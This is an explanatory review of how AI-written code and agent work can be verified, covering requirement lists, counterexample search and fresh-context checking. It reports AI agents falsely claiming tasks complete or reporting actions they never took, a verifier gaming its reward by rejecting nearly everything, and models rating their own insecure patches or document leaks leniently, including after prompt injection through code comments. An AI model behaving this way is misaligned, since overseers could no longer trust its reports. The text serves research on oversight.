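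Sion and April had registered two comparisons in advance. One compared the solver's tests with the two-pass tests written by a fresh verifier using the same model. On 34 of the 46 faults, the two sets did equally well over the five runs. Of the other 12, the verifier did better on 11 and the solver on one. If neither set were better, each of those 12 faults would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 times in 1,000. On the two services that other models had written, the verifier did better on seven faults and the solver on none, but all seven were in room booking.

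A fresh context therefore helped, at least on two of the three services. It is less clear that starting from the specification helped. Sion and April conclude that the specification-first tests were responsible for most of the fault detection. The two-pass verifier made 220 detections out of a possible 230 (46 faults in five runs each). The first-pass tests alone caught 27 of these, the second-pass tests alone caught 7, and both caught the other 186. But the verifier could read its first set of tests while writing the second, so it had little reason to repeat those tests.

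A fairer comparison is between the verifier that had only the specification and the one that had the code from the start. The one with the code did slightly better, with 219 detections to 216 after the researchers repaired the bug, but it also got extra help from seeing altered programs that its tests had failed to catch.

This does not show that it is safe to read the code first, because no verifier saw a wrong program that might have misled it. The solver made no errors of its own in any of the 15 runs, and a correct program can only lead a verifier towards the right interpretation.

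For the same reason, the study provides no false-accept rate for errors that a solver actually makes, and verifier gain was zero. The verifiers' tests used about 67,000 to 126,000 tokens per run and could be useful only if a later edit broke one of the programs.

The specification-first pass had a clearer advantage in finding ambiguities. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents specification. One was whether case-insensitive matching extends to letters outside the basic English set. Verifiers that had only the specification asked about this in four of five runs, and two-pass verifiers in three. The specification-only verifiers also asked in three runs whether an empty payment key is valid, and the two-pass verifiers asked in five. The solver and the verifiers that started with the code never raised either question. A program has to do something in these cases,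 so someone who reads it first may not notice that the specification left the choice open.

The first pass still missed some questions. No verifier raised the question in Sion and April's own sample contract of whether an administrator may read all documents. The GPT-5.5 verifier also worked from the specification first, but it missed the questions about letters and about payment keys.

In the other registered comparison, between the two models, the Sonnet verifier did better than the GPT-5.5 verifier on 13 faults, worse on none and equally well on 33. The GPT-5.5 verifier used about 70,000 tokens per run, compared with 126,000 for Sonnet, so it may simply have done less work. With only one pair of models, the experiment can't separate the effect of using a different provider from the effect of using a weaker or less thorough tester.

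### Invented and over-strict conditions

Even a false-oracle rate of 0.7% can block many correct programs, because a strict gate rejects a program that fails a single test. If each of 100 tests has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the suite contains at least one wrong test about half of the time. The two-pass tests blocked a correct program roughly that often. A wrong test does no harm if the program happens to pass it, which is how the GPT-5.5 verifier could have the highest false-oracle rate and still block nothing.

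Most of the false oracles in Sion and April's study turned an open point into a requirement. Some tests required the service to accept passwords containing characters that a computer cannot encode, though the specification left this open. The researchers identified false oracles by running every test on a reference program and discarding those that failed, but this method misses an invented requirement if the reference program happens to meet it. The reference program accepted such passwords, so two of these tests were kept, and each blocked a correct program.

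A better screen is to ask where each condition comes from. Hao and colleagues use a reviewer that checks whether each criterion follows from the materials available to the solver, without seeing the private plan behind the task. For a requirement list, this means citing the passage in the specification that supports each condition, as in the last column of the document service table. A condition with no such passage becomes an open question.

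A condition can also be based on the specification and still be too strict. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on turning task descriptions into executable conditions on a program's inputs and results. A set of conditions passed only if it accepted every example of correct behaviour and rejected every incorrect one.

The best model, GPT-5-mini, passed on 47.0% of 2,494 self-contained programming exercises. Its conditions accepted every correct example on 82.0% of the exercises but rejected every incorrect one on only 59.7%, so they were more often too loose than too strict. The all-or-nothing scoring makes the result look worse than it is, because the conditions accepted 88.5% of individual correct examples and rejected 95.5% of individual incorrect ones.

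The pattern reversed on 500 issues from real software projects. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed on 20.2% of them. Its conditions accepted all correct behaviour on 37.4% of the issues and rejected all incorrect behaviour on 57.2%. Excessive strictness was only part of the cause. About 45% of the model's failures came from conditions that could not run properly, for instance because they used a name it had never defined, and so failed good and bad programs alike.

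Another 35% were real mistakes about what the task required, which Chen and colleagues sort into three kinds. Some conditions ruled out legitimate results, such as one that listed the permitted types of output and left out ordinary decimal numbers. Others depended on a program's private variables, so they would fail a solution that did the same job in a different way. The rest assumed that data came in a particular format. Requirements for the document service could contain all three kinds of mistake. For example, a condition that the ownership check must happen in a certain function would fail a program that never loads other users' documents.

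All 15 models are from 2025, so the rates are probably out of date, but the kinds of mistake are still worth looking for. Seeing a project's existing code may encourage these mistakes. On the real projects, the models could see the code that needed fixing, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the models often tied their conditions to that implementation.

Flawed conditions were still useful for choosing between solutions. Chen and colleagues had two Qwen3 models each write ten solutions to every exercise, then rank the solutions by how well they satisfied conditions that the same model had written. Fewer than one in five sets of conditions would have passed the strict test, but picking the top-ranked solution instead of a random one still raised accuracy from 59.4% to 62.2% for the smaller model and from 71.2% to 73.9% for the larger. A condition so strict that every candidate fails it doesn't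 change their ranking, but it would reject them all if solutions had to satisfy every condition to be accepted.

### Omissions that two lists share

Most invented conditions are eventually noticed because a correct program fails and someone objects, but a missing condition produces no failure. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents leave out when they write tests from a specification alone. In *TestSuiteBench*, they gave six coding agents the specifications of 165 command-line programs, each typically about 5,600 words long, and asked for complete test suites. They then ran each suite on an average of 74 faulty versions of the program, each of which broke one requirement.

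Claude Opus 5 wrote the best test suites, which caught 55.5% of the faulty versions. GPT-6 Astra's suites caught 50.1%, and the other four agents' suites caught less than 40%. The agents had mostly understood the specifications. The reference program passed 96.1% of Opus 5's tests, and the programs Opus 5 wrote from the same specifications passed 91.8% of the reference tests. Unclear wording in the specifications does not explain the gaps in the suites either, because letting GPT-5.6 Sol also run a working copy of the program only raised its catch rate from 37.7% to 38.1%.

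Agents often tested the main function and left out combinations of inputs. One program could search several files at once, and a faulty version ignored the second file. Opus 5 tested the search with two files and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol used only one file and missed the fault. A programmer who loops over all the files handles the second one automatically, but a tester has to think of trying two. That may be why the same agent can write a nearly correct program but a poor set of tests.

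In other cases the agent thought of the condition but wrote a weak check. One program could produce a setup script for the Elvish command shell, but a faulty version produced a script for a different shell. Opus 5 requested the Elvish script but checked only that it was long and mentioned the program's commands, so the wrong script passed. On the document service, a test that checks only that Anna's search "returns some results" would be just as weak.

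These scores are much lower than the 95.4% in Sion and April's experiment, partly because the tasks are larger and partly because Egashira and colleagues looked for faults that break one narrow behaviour. For 73% of these faults, exactly one test in the reference suite detects the fault, and the typical suite has 679 tests. The scores therefore don't estimate the share of ordinary errors that the agents' tests would catch, but they do show that a suite of valid tests can leave many requirements unchecked.

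A second list by a different model added few of the missing requirements. Egashira and colleagues combined the suites of Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5's suites alone caught 54% of all 12,130 faulty versions, and the three together caught 59%. All three therefore missed 41%, whereas their individual scores imply that they would have missed only about 18% if the agents had overlooked requirements independently. As with solvers' errors, some requirements are harder than others for every model, so two lists can agree and both be incomplete.

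Increasing the reasoning effort helped more than adding a second model. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 46.5% of the faulty versions, compared with 31.3% at its lowest, for about five times the cost. The specification mattered even more. When the researchers replaced their detailed specifications for 30 of the programs with the developers' own documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 40% fewer tests and its score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. A verifier can't derive conditions from details that nobody wrote down, so a thin specification needs work before a verifier lists the requirements.

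If agreement between two lists is weak evidence, the list has to be compared with the source. Hao and colleagues do this with a second review, which works in the opposite direction to their check for invented criteria. It starts from the original obligations and traces each one through the task materials to the final criteria. This can expose an obligation missing from both the request and the criteria, which a comparison of those two documents would miss. The equivalent for a requirement list is to go through the specification and mark which condition covers each sentence. An unmarked sentence may indicate a missing requirement. Hao and colleagues measured how much agents improved after training on the resulting tasks but not how many omissions the review caught, so its effectiveness at finding them remains untested.

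One of their own cases shows how a long list of criteria can miss an error. An agent had to close a company's payroll and deliver six linked files, and a judge checked the result against 29 criteria. Several were quite subtle, such as the requirement that when the company held back one employee's net pay, the full cost of $1,760 still had to appear in the accounts. On its second attempt, the agent met all 29 criteria. A separate audit of the files then found that the agent had deducted 19.5% tax from payments outside the normal pay cycle, where the rules required 22%. An employee owed $96 before tax would have received $77.28 instead of $74.88. The first attempt, which met only 20 of the criteria, contained the same error, so comparing the two attempts would not have exposed it either.

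## Searching for a counterexample

Each condition on a requirement list makes a claim about every permitted input, so a single input that violates it refutes the program. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write such a claim as

for every input x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)).

Here f(x) is the program's output on x. The precondition pre(x) is true if the specification permits x, and the property P(x, f(x)) is true if the output is acceptable for that input. A counterexample is an input x for which pre(x) is true and P(x, f(x)) is false. If the specification guarantees a positive radius, r = −1 is not a counterexample, even if the program returns nonsense for it.

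Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the program once. If a verifier reports only that the geometry looks wrong, someone still has to decide whether to believe the report.

### The parts of a search

A search needs a *generator* to produce inputs, a *validity check* to discard inputs the specification forbids, an oracle to judge the output on the rest, and a *reducer* to simplify any input that fails.

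The generator can draw inputs at random, test the edges of the permitted range, or target a suspected weakness in the code. For large inputs, the verifier usually writes a short program that prints the input, since a model can't reliably type out a network with 100,000 nodes. Letting the solver's code guide the generator is fairly safe. If the code misleads the verifier about where to look, some inputs are wasted, but this doesn't cause a wrong output to be judged correct. An oracle that follows the solver's code can cause that error.

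If the validity check is too loose, the search reports failures on invalid inputs, and if it is too strict, the search discards real failures. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests for both problems before using the check on contest programs. A model writes inputs that break the rules, to see whether the check accepts them, and unusual but legal inputs, to see whether it rejects them. The model then fixes any errors this reveals in the check. Human experts had to step in on fewer than 5% of cases, mostly hard problems.

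In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a model writes the check for whether an input is allowed, using only the problem statement and without seeing the failing inputs that the check will be applied to. The agents seemed to have caught another 1,094 programs, but the check excluded them because they had failed only on forbidden inputs.

A random search on the circle task might first find a failure with the points (−7.31, 2.06), (5.48, 3.92) and (−0.77, 3.40) and r = 8. A reducer then tries simpler versions, such as rounder coordinates or zeros, and keeps each one that still fails. Hypothesis, a Python testing library, does this automatically. The reducer also has to check that each simpler version triggers the same fault. If it moves the third point onto the line between the other two, the triangle's area becomes zero and the solver's formula divides by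 zero, and any resulting crash is a separate fault from using the wrong circle.

### An input that refutes the circle program

For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) with r = 3, the correct answer is "yes". The smallest circle that contains all three points has the longest side, of length 4, as its diameter. Its centre is (2, 0) and its radius is 2, and the third point lies only 0.5 from the centre.

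The solver's program computes the radius of the circle through the points. The two shorter sides each have length √4.25 and the area is 1, so the radius is abc/(4K) = (4 × 4.25)/4 = 4.25. That exceeds 3, so the program returns "no".

A verifier that works out the expected answer with the same formula also gets 4.25, expects "no" and passes the program.

A second verifier proposes the centre (2, 0) without computing a radius, and measures the distance to each point, which gives 2, 2 and 0.5. All three are at most 3, so a circle of radius 3 around that centre contains the points and the answer "no" is wrong. This proves the error even if the verifier found the centre by a lucky guess.

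This test can only refute a wrong "no". Refuting a wrong "yes" means ruling out every centre, because another centre might cover the points where one fails. A grid can do this with a small safety margin. On a square grid with spacing h, every position in the plane is within h/√2 of a grid point. If the three points fit inside a circle of radius r, some grid point has all three within r + h/√2. If no grid point does, the correct answer is "no". With a spacing of 0.1, the margin is about 0.07. The verifier should record a case as undecided if some grid point has all three points within r plus this margin, but none has them all within r.

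### What each oracle assumes

The circle task is convenient because checking a proposed centre is much easier than finding the best one. When checking a solution is not much easier than finding one, the verifier has to choose among oracles that rely on different assumptions.

| Oracle | What it assumes | When it misses the solver's error |
|---|---|---|
| A slow program that tries every possibility | The fault shows up on small inputs | Both programs follow the same misreading of the task |
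| A second implementation | Its author makes different mistakes | Both programs give the same wrong output |
| A general property of the output | The specification implies the property | The wrong output also has the property |
| A relation between two runs | The specification implies the relation | The error affects both runs alike |
| A crash | A correct program never crashes on a permitted input | The program finishes and returns a wrong answer |

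A slow program leaves out the clever step where the solver may have gone wrong, but it helps only if its author understood the task. If both authors wrongly think that a point on the edge of a circle counts as outside it, the two programs will give the same wrong answer, however thoroughly the slow one searches.

A second implementation can handle larger inputs, but it is more likely to use the same method as the solver. In the missile-defence experiment, more than a third of the agents' programs that passed the first screen probably failed on the same set of inputs. Adding more implementations does not necessarily help. On 15 inputs in Xie and colleagues' study, several model-written programs gave the same wrong answer and outvoted three human-written programs that agreed on the correct one. When two programs disagree, the verifier still has to find out which is wrong.

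The worst choice for the second implementation is the program under test, a mistake that *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) calls a "circularity of error". According to *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), this risk is greatest when the task description is ambiguous.

*Property-based testing* checks a general property on many generated inputs, without needing the exact answer for each one. In the circle task, for example, the answer must be "yes" if two of the points lie within r of the third. The solver's program violates this property on the input above, where (2, 0.5) is about 2.06 from each of the other points.

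But a property can be correct and still fail to reveal a particular error. For example, the answer must be "no" if two points are more than 2r apart. The solver's program always satisfies this property, because the circle through the points is never smaller than the smallest circle around them. Naziri and colleagues give a similar example with a sorting program. A test that checks only whether the output is in order will pass a program that loses some items, so it must also check that the output contains the same items as the input.

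*Metamorphic testing* runs the program twice and checks a relation between the outputs. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the whole circle problem should leave the answer unchanged. The solver's program passes all three checks, because the radius it computes responds to each change as the correct radius does.

A better relation uses the fact that a circle containing a triangle also contains every point inside the triangle. So moving one of the three points to somewhere inside the triangle can never change the correct answer from "yes" to "no". For (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 2) with r = 3, the program returns "yes". When the third point is moved down to (2, 0.5), it returns "no". The verifier can therefore tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing which.

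*Fuzzing* runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and usually checks only for crashes or similar breakdowns, which requires no understanding of the task. It could find the division by zero in the circle program but would not detect the wrong circle.

Naziri and colleagues compared these approaches on ten widely used programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compilers GCC and Clang. A coding agent using Claude Opus 5 or GLM-5.3-Flash wrote property-based tests for them. It took most of its properties from the documentation, and 41% of its oracles compared the output with another run or another implementation. On the two compilers, two specialised fuzzers found 23 and 4 crashes, and the agent's tests found 4, with no overlap. But most of the bugs the agent found across the ten programs were wrong results, which a fuzzer looking for crashes would miss.

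The researchers sent 180 bug reports to the programs' maintainers. Other people had also reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136, the maintainers had confirmed 65, rejected 3, and not yet answered the rest. These results show that models can now write properties that catch real errors in mature software, but they don't measure how many errors the tests missed.

Earlier models did worse. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes an older experiment in which the models' properties were often false or trivial, such as that a function returns a value of the right type. Later, when the agent that Naziri and colleagues used ran on Claude Opus 4.1, its developers reviewed 50 of its more promising bug reports and judged 28 to be real.

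### How often models find one

At the start of 2025, models were bad at finding counterexamples. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected 324 wrong programs from contests on the website Codeforces into a benchmark called REFUTE. The model received a problem and a wrong program for it, and had to produce an input on which the program failed. That input was tested with a validity check and a correct solution to the problem.

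OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, found counterexamples to fewer than 9% of the incorrect programs, although judging by its contest rating it could solve about 48% of the problems. Showing it a correct solution raised its success only to 9.3%. The researchers deliberately made the set hard by removing programs that random inputs could break and favouring those that had passed all the organisers' tests.

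Sinha and colleagues also told models to write a random generator and a slow but simple solution to serve as the oracle. About 35% of these searches ended with an input that did not refute the solution being tested, and in 86% of those cases the slow solution was wrong. DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1% when it could compare outputs with a correct solution instead, so a bad oracle had limited it at least as much as a bad generator.

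Models have since become much better at finding counterexamples. In *CodeHacker*, Shi and colleagues used wrong programs that had passed a benchmark's tests but failed the official ones. DeepSeek V3.2 found inputs that made 64.8% of them fail, or 23.8% with its extended reasoning switched off. These results are not directly comparable with REFUTE's, because REFUTE left out programs that were merely too slow or used too much memory, while *CodeHacker* counts those failures.

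The agent in *CodeHacker* first tests its suspicions about a program by running it on small inputs. It can also calculate, for example, whether an intermediate value will grow too large for the computer to store. It then writes a generator for the full-sized input and revises it if the attempt fails. These revisions contributed more than any other component. Without them, GPT-5-Mini's success rate fell from 51.4% to 46.6%.

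Shi and colleagues added the resulting inputs to the benchmark. On 1,000 ordinary problems, its false-accept rate fell from 14.3% to 3.7%, while the share of correct programs it accepted hardly changed (from 96.0% to 95.9%). They had built the inputs against wrong programs from the same collection, so the improvement on new programs would probably be smaller.

A search can also work well without access to the program being tested. Xie and colleagues gave coding agents a problem statement and one correct solution and asked for up to 50 difficult inputs. They used these inputs to test 20,375 human-written programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. One agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, found errors in 589 of them (2.9%), and five agents together found errors in 906.

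Xie and colleagues confirmed each failure by comparing the program's output with an answer on which eight accepted human programs agreed. The agreed answer was sometimes wrong. They withdrew 125 of the first agent's 729 reproducible failures because most of a larger sample of accepted programs gave the same output as the supposedly faulty one. Nearly all of those 125 came from a single problem. A verifier that relied on the eight programs would have rejected more than a hundred correct solutions to it.

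On programs that AtCoder had rejected, the agents' inputs caught 91.9% to 93.2% of the logic errors, compared with 93.6% for the official tests. The same number of random inputs caught about 11 percentage points fewer than the official tests, because they found the easy errors quickly and then stopped finding new ones. In an experiment on another collection, a single random input caught more than a single input from the agent, but later in the search each extra input from the agent added nearly six times as much as an extra random input.

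Xie and colleagues also tested programs written by models. On 41 recent Codeforces problems, 50 inputs written by an agent caught 95.2% of 63 wrong programs, compared with 80.9% for the best earlier method. These percentages overstate every method's performance, because the 63 include only programs that at least one method caught. Being able to run code again made a large difference. On nearly the same set, DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 90.3% as an agent but 66.5% when it had to write all the inputs in one reply.

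Most verifiers will have no correct solution to work from. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this harder case with a verifier called Arbiter, which gets only the problem statement and the program, and can run its own experiments. Arbiter must accept or reject the program. If it rejects a program that compiles, it must also give an input on which the program fails. The researchers used correct solutions only to score the results.

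Training raised the share of wrong programs that Arbiter broke from 40.6% to 62.7%. Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model, broke 75.7% without running any code, and the best model in the comparison broke 81.5%. The hardest group was 1,046 programs that had passed a contest site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. Opus 4.8 broke 67.1% of these and Arbiter broke 50.7%.

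The training also showed why a verifier should have to produce an input that breaks the program. In one trial, Deng and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could earn most of the reward by rejecting nearly everything. It almost stopped running code, and its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. They therefore gave it 0.05 points for a correct rejection and a further 0.75 for an input that broke the program.

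A targeted search works best alongside ordinary tests. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Solvita*, compared a suite of tests with checked answers, a search aimed at the particular program, and both together. With GPT-5.4, the three arrangements gave these results:

| Check | Wrong solutions caught | Correct solutions accepted | f/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 79.8% | 96.1% | 0.21 |
| Targeted search | 85.2% | 91.8% | 0.16 |
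| Both | 90.6% | 95.4% | 0.10 |

The last column shows the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is wrong. Using both checks halves this factor compared with using the tests alone. Still, 9.4% of the wrong solutions passed both checks. Only about 3% would have passed if the checks failed independently, so some errors are hard for both methods to catch.

The combination also accepted more correct solutions than the search did alone, so it must have accepted some that the search had wrongly rejected. The system therefore did not reject every program that failed either check.

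### Counterexamples in mathematics

A single counterexample refutes a general claim in mathematics, just as a single failing input shows that a program is incorrect. For example, the function |x| is continuous but has no derivative at 0, so it refutes the claim that every continuous function is differentiable. If the verifier writes the claim in a formal language, a proof checker can confirm that a proposed counterexample satisfies the hypotheses and violates the conclusion. This is a more reliable oracle than is available for most programming tasks.

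Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, trained two small models. One proposes a counterexample, and the other writes a proof that the counterexample is valid. The proof checker Lean 4 then verifies the proof. To get enough training problems, they took known theorems and removed a hypothesis from each.

For example, if x < y and x ≥ 0, then x² < y². Without x ≥ 0, the claim is false, as x = −2 and y = 1 show. Any such counterexample must violate the missing hypothesis, because otherwise the original theorem would rule it out. The training therefore gives partial credit for proving that violation, even when the rest of the proof fails. The method produced about 575,000 problems, though some have no counterexample because the theorem holds without the hypothesis.

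The trained models solved 222 of 1,058 problems from textbooks of counterexamples at the first attempt, compared with 127 for the next best system. With nine attempts, the figures were 302 and 224.

Two other sets come closer to checking a solver's work. One contains about 3,000 faulty translations of true theorems into formal language, and the other about 3,000 claims from a proving system's reasoning steps. The trained models refuted 174 of the translations and 213 of the claims on the first attempt, and about a tenth of each set within nine attempts. Some of the problems contain mistakes of their own, so Li and colleagues report counts instead of success rates. Their models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and current large models may do much better.

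The proof checker evaluates only the formal statement. If a verifier leaves out a condition when translating the solver's claim, it may find a valid counterexample to something the solver never claimed. Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original claim before rejecting the solution.

### What an empty search shows

If a search finds no counterexample, the program may be correct, or the search may have been too weak. When the inputs are random, simple arithmetic gives a limit on how faulty the program could be.

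If a program passes n independent, randomly generated inputs, its failure rate on such inputs is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A program that fails on a share p of inputs passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small and drops below 5% once np exceeds about 3. For 200 inputs, the limit is 1.5%. The Python testing library Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, so if we treat them as independent, a run with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 3%.

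Two hundred random trials give only a weak guarantee against rare faults. The most common fault in the agents' missile-defence programs affected 419 inputs in a million, so 200 trials would have a 1 − (1 − 0.000419)²⁰⁰, or about 8%, chance of catching it. Raising that chance to 95% would require roughly 7,150 trials.

The limit also applies only to inputs that resemble the generator's. If a generator produces only equilateral triangles, the faulty circle program will pass a million trials. The resulting limit on the failure rate, 3 in a million, is correct for equilateral triangles but does not cover obtuse ones, which were never tested.

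The 3/n rule doesn't apply to a targeted search, because the model chose the inputs instead of drawing them at random. The useful figure is how often the search breaks programs known to be wrong. Opus 4.8 broke 75.7% of them for Deng and colleagues, so a verifier that accepts every program the search fails to break would have a false-accept rate of 24.3%. If a solver gets 20% of its tasks wrong, this would raise the share of accepted solutions that are correct from 80% to about 94%, provided that every rejection rests on a confirmed counterexample. Deng and colleagues tested contest programs, so anyone checking other work would need to measure the rate again.

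A verifier can catch more errors if it may also reject programs that it only suspects are wrong. On the harder of two groups of recent contest problems, Arbiter found counterexamples for about 79% of the wrong programs and rejected about 89%, according to the precision and recall that Deng and colleagues report. Rejecting programs on suspicion also led it to reject about 23% of the correct ones. When the researchers added a penalty for accepting wrong programs, Arbiter rejected about 93% of the wrong programs and 37% of the correct ones. They left the penalty out of the final version.

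## Keeping the solver's reasoning out of the check

A counterexample search needs a program that the verifier can run repeatedly. An agent that has updated a spending report or changed a phone's settings leaves only one result, and the quickest way to judge it is to read the agent's own account, which can be false. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classified 648 cases in which a model failed the same workflow task in all three attempts. In 14.2% of them the agent declared the task complete without attempting all the required steps, and in another 2.5% it reported an action it had never carried out.

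### Setting up the check

1. Open a fresh context. Asking the solver to act as a reviewer in the same conversation does not count.
2. Supply the original task, word for word, and the solution. Leave out the solver's explanation, its tests and its claim that the work is finished.
3. Have the verifier write down what it expects before it opens the solution. For a program, this is the frozen requirement list. For a spending report, it could be the February total that the verifier gets by adding up the account data itself.
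4. Let the verifier inspect the files, databases or screens itself, with read-only access. If it could also write, it might create the evidence it is looking for, for instance by saving a note that the solver had left unsaved.
5. Record the evidence for each verdict, with a location that someone else can look up, such as a file path or the number of a log entry.
6. Mark a requirement as met only if evidence supports it. Otherwise it is unmet or undecided, however plausible the solution looks.

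*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) enforces the read-only rule in software. The verifier can use only a fixed list of reading commands, and the software rejects arguments that could run other commands. It also compares fingerprints of the stored data taken before and after the check.

Existing systems handle the last step differently. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) marks a requirement as unmet if the verifier runs out of budget, and attaches a note that the evidence was missing. VeriCUA gives no verdict when it can inspect a live machine but can't determine whether the task was completed. Neither outcome lets the work through, but the difference matters to whoever handles it next, because "unmet" suggests a fault to repair, while "undecided" may only mean that the verifier couldn't open a file.

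### Rating one's own work in the same conversation

Users often skip the first step. They ask a coding agent for a patch (a change to existing code) and then ask in the same conversation whether the patch is correct. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the answers of ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

They compared three arrangements. In the first, the model saw the patch in a new context, as material from the user. In the second, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

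For code correctness, the models wrote patches for problems from real software projects and rated them on a ten-point scale. A patch counted as correct if it passed the project's tests. Khullar and colleagues use *AUROC* to measure how well the ratings separate correct patches from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect rater scores 1 and a rater that guesses scores 0.5.

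The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new context, 0.92 when the patch was its earlier reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The ratings therefore put the wrong patch first in about 1 of every 100 pairs in a new context and about 11 of every 100 in a single reply. These figures appear to come from GPT-5 rating its own patches, not from all ten models.

The ratings got worse at separating correct patches from wrong ones because ratings rose more for the wrong patches. If a team accepts every patch rated above a fixed score, sets that score using ratings from fresh contexts, and then asks for ratings in the solver's conversation, more wrong patches will pass.

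The layout of the conversation alone does not explain the effect. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same two layouts, its AUROC was 0.99 in both. The bias was strongest when a model rated its own work, so a team that tests its reviewer on stored patches by other authors may miss it.

The bias also affected judgements of risk. Khullar and colleagues planted instructions in code comments that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when it had leaked the documents itself earlier in the conversation. Reversals in the other direction also happened but were 5 to 10 times rarer.

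Stating who wrote the patch had little effect. In a new context, a model's average risk rating typically stayed within half a point whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before judging insecure code did not consistently reduce the bias.

The experiments used short exchanges, and the effect did not appear in every combination of model and task. Seven of the ten models rated essays they had not written as more harmful, on average, when the essays were presented as their own. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the bias in current ones is unknown. Still, using a new context is a precaution with few drawbacks. The main one is that the provider has to process the material again instead of reusing its stored work on the solver's conversation.

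This bias differs from a model's preference for its own style, which may partly explain why the judges in Goel and colleagues' study favoured models that resembled them. A style preference shows up when a judge compares different texts, and it can be hard to tell from a correct judgement that one text is better. Khullar and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only where it appeared. A fresh context therefore removes the self-attribution, but a solution written by the same model is still in the verifier's own style, and only using a different model can help with that.

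### An early version of the idea

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) tested a method in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers them, and then revises the draft. In the *factored* variant, the model answers each question in a separate prompt that does not contain the draft, so it can't copy the draft's errors.

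The test used short biographies written by Llama 65B, scored by the share of stated facts that were correct. The score rose from 55.9 to 60.8 when the model answered the questions with the draft in view, and to 63.7 in the factored variant, which hid the draft. Adding a step that explicitly compared the answers with the draft raised it to 71.4. Hiding the draft helped, but less than the explicit comparison did. The model wrote its questions after reading the draft, so it was unlikely to ask about anything the draft had left out.

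Later work supports the same conclusion. Khullar and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models corrected errors from outside sources but missed identical errors in their own output. Sion and April found that a fresh copy of the solver's model wrote more effective tests than the solver did, as measured on seeded faults.

### Three ways to gather evidence

A verifier that doesn't see the solver's account needs other evidence. Three systems from 2026 get it from the environment where the agent worked.

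| System | Work it checks | Sources of evidence | How it tests the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanayei and colleagues | Personal-assistant tasks | Final files and data, and a record of the agent's actions | A separate step compares each claim with its source |
| VeriCUA | Tasks on phones, desktops and websites | Screens, files, databases and recorded runs | The agent's own statements can't confirm a requirement |
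| Claw-Eval | Office services, visual media and consultations | Action record, logs kept by the services, and a snapshot taken afterwards | Fixed rules where possible, and a model for the rest |

Sanayei and colleagues illustrate their method with a request to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replied only that it had updated the report. One requirement was that the Amazon total in the report match the account data. The verifier looked up both totals and found $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the data the agent had retrieved.

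The model that finds such a discrepancy can't record it as fact until it has been checked. The model must state a claim and cite its evidence, and a separate step then fetches the cited material. Simple values are compared mechanically. Claims that need interpretation go to another model call, which receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigating model's reasoning can't influence it. A verdict stands only if verified claims support it, and each verdict comes with a receipt listing those claims.

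Sanayei and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks with 2,586 requirements that human annotators had judged. Their main measure, *F1*, combines the share of unmet requirements the verifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect verifier scores 1. With GPT-5.6 Sol, their verifier scored 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best of four other verifiers. A verifier that read only the request and the agent's final reply scored 0.65.

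Their verifier flagged 97% of the unmet requirements, so its false-accept rate per requirement was about 3%. The published figures imply a false-reject rate of about 3% as well. The average task had 26 requirements, so if the errors were independent, the verifier would report at least one false fault in about half of the tasks that an agent had done perfectly.

Most of those false faults would come from the wording of the requirements. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 cases in which the verifier disagreed with the annotators. In 48 of them, the verifier had read a requirement more strictly than the annotators had, and only three were disagreements about what the evidence showed.

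They also altered recorded runs to create 637 faulty cases, each paired with a clean one. The verifier detected 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean cases. The verifier that was given only the final reply did worse than chance, detecting 51% of the faults and raising a false alarm on 68% of the clean cases. When it was also given the full action record, it detected 84% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 13% of the clean cases.

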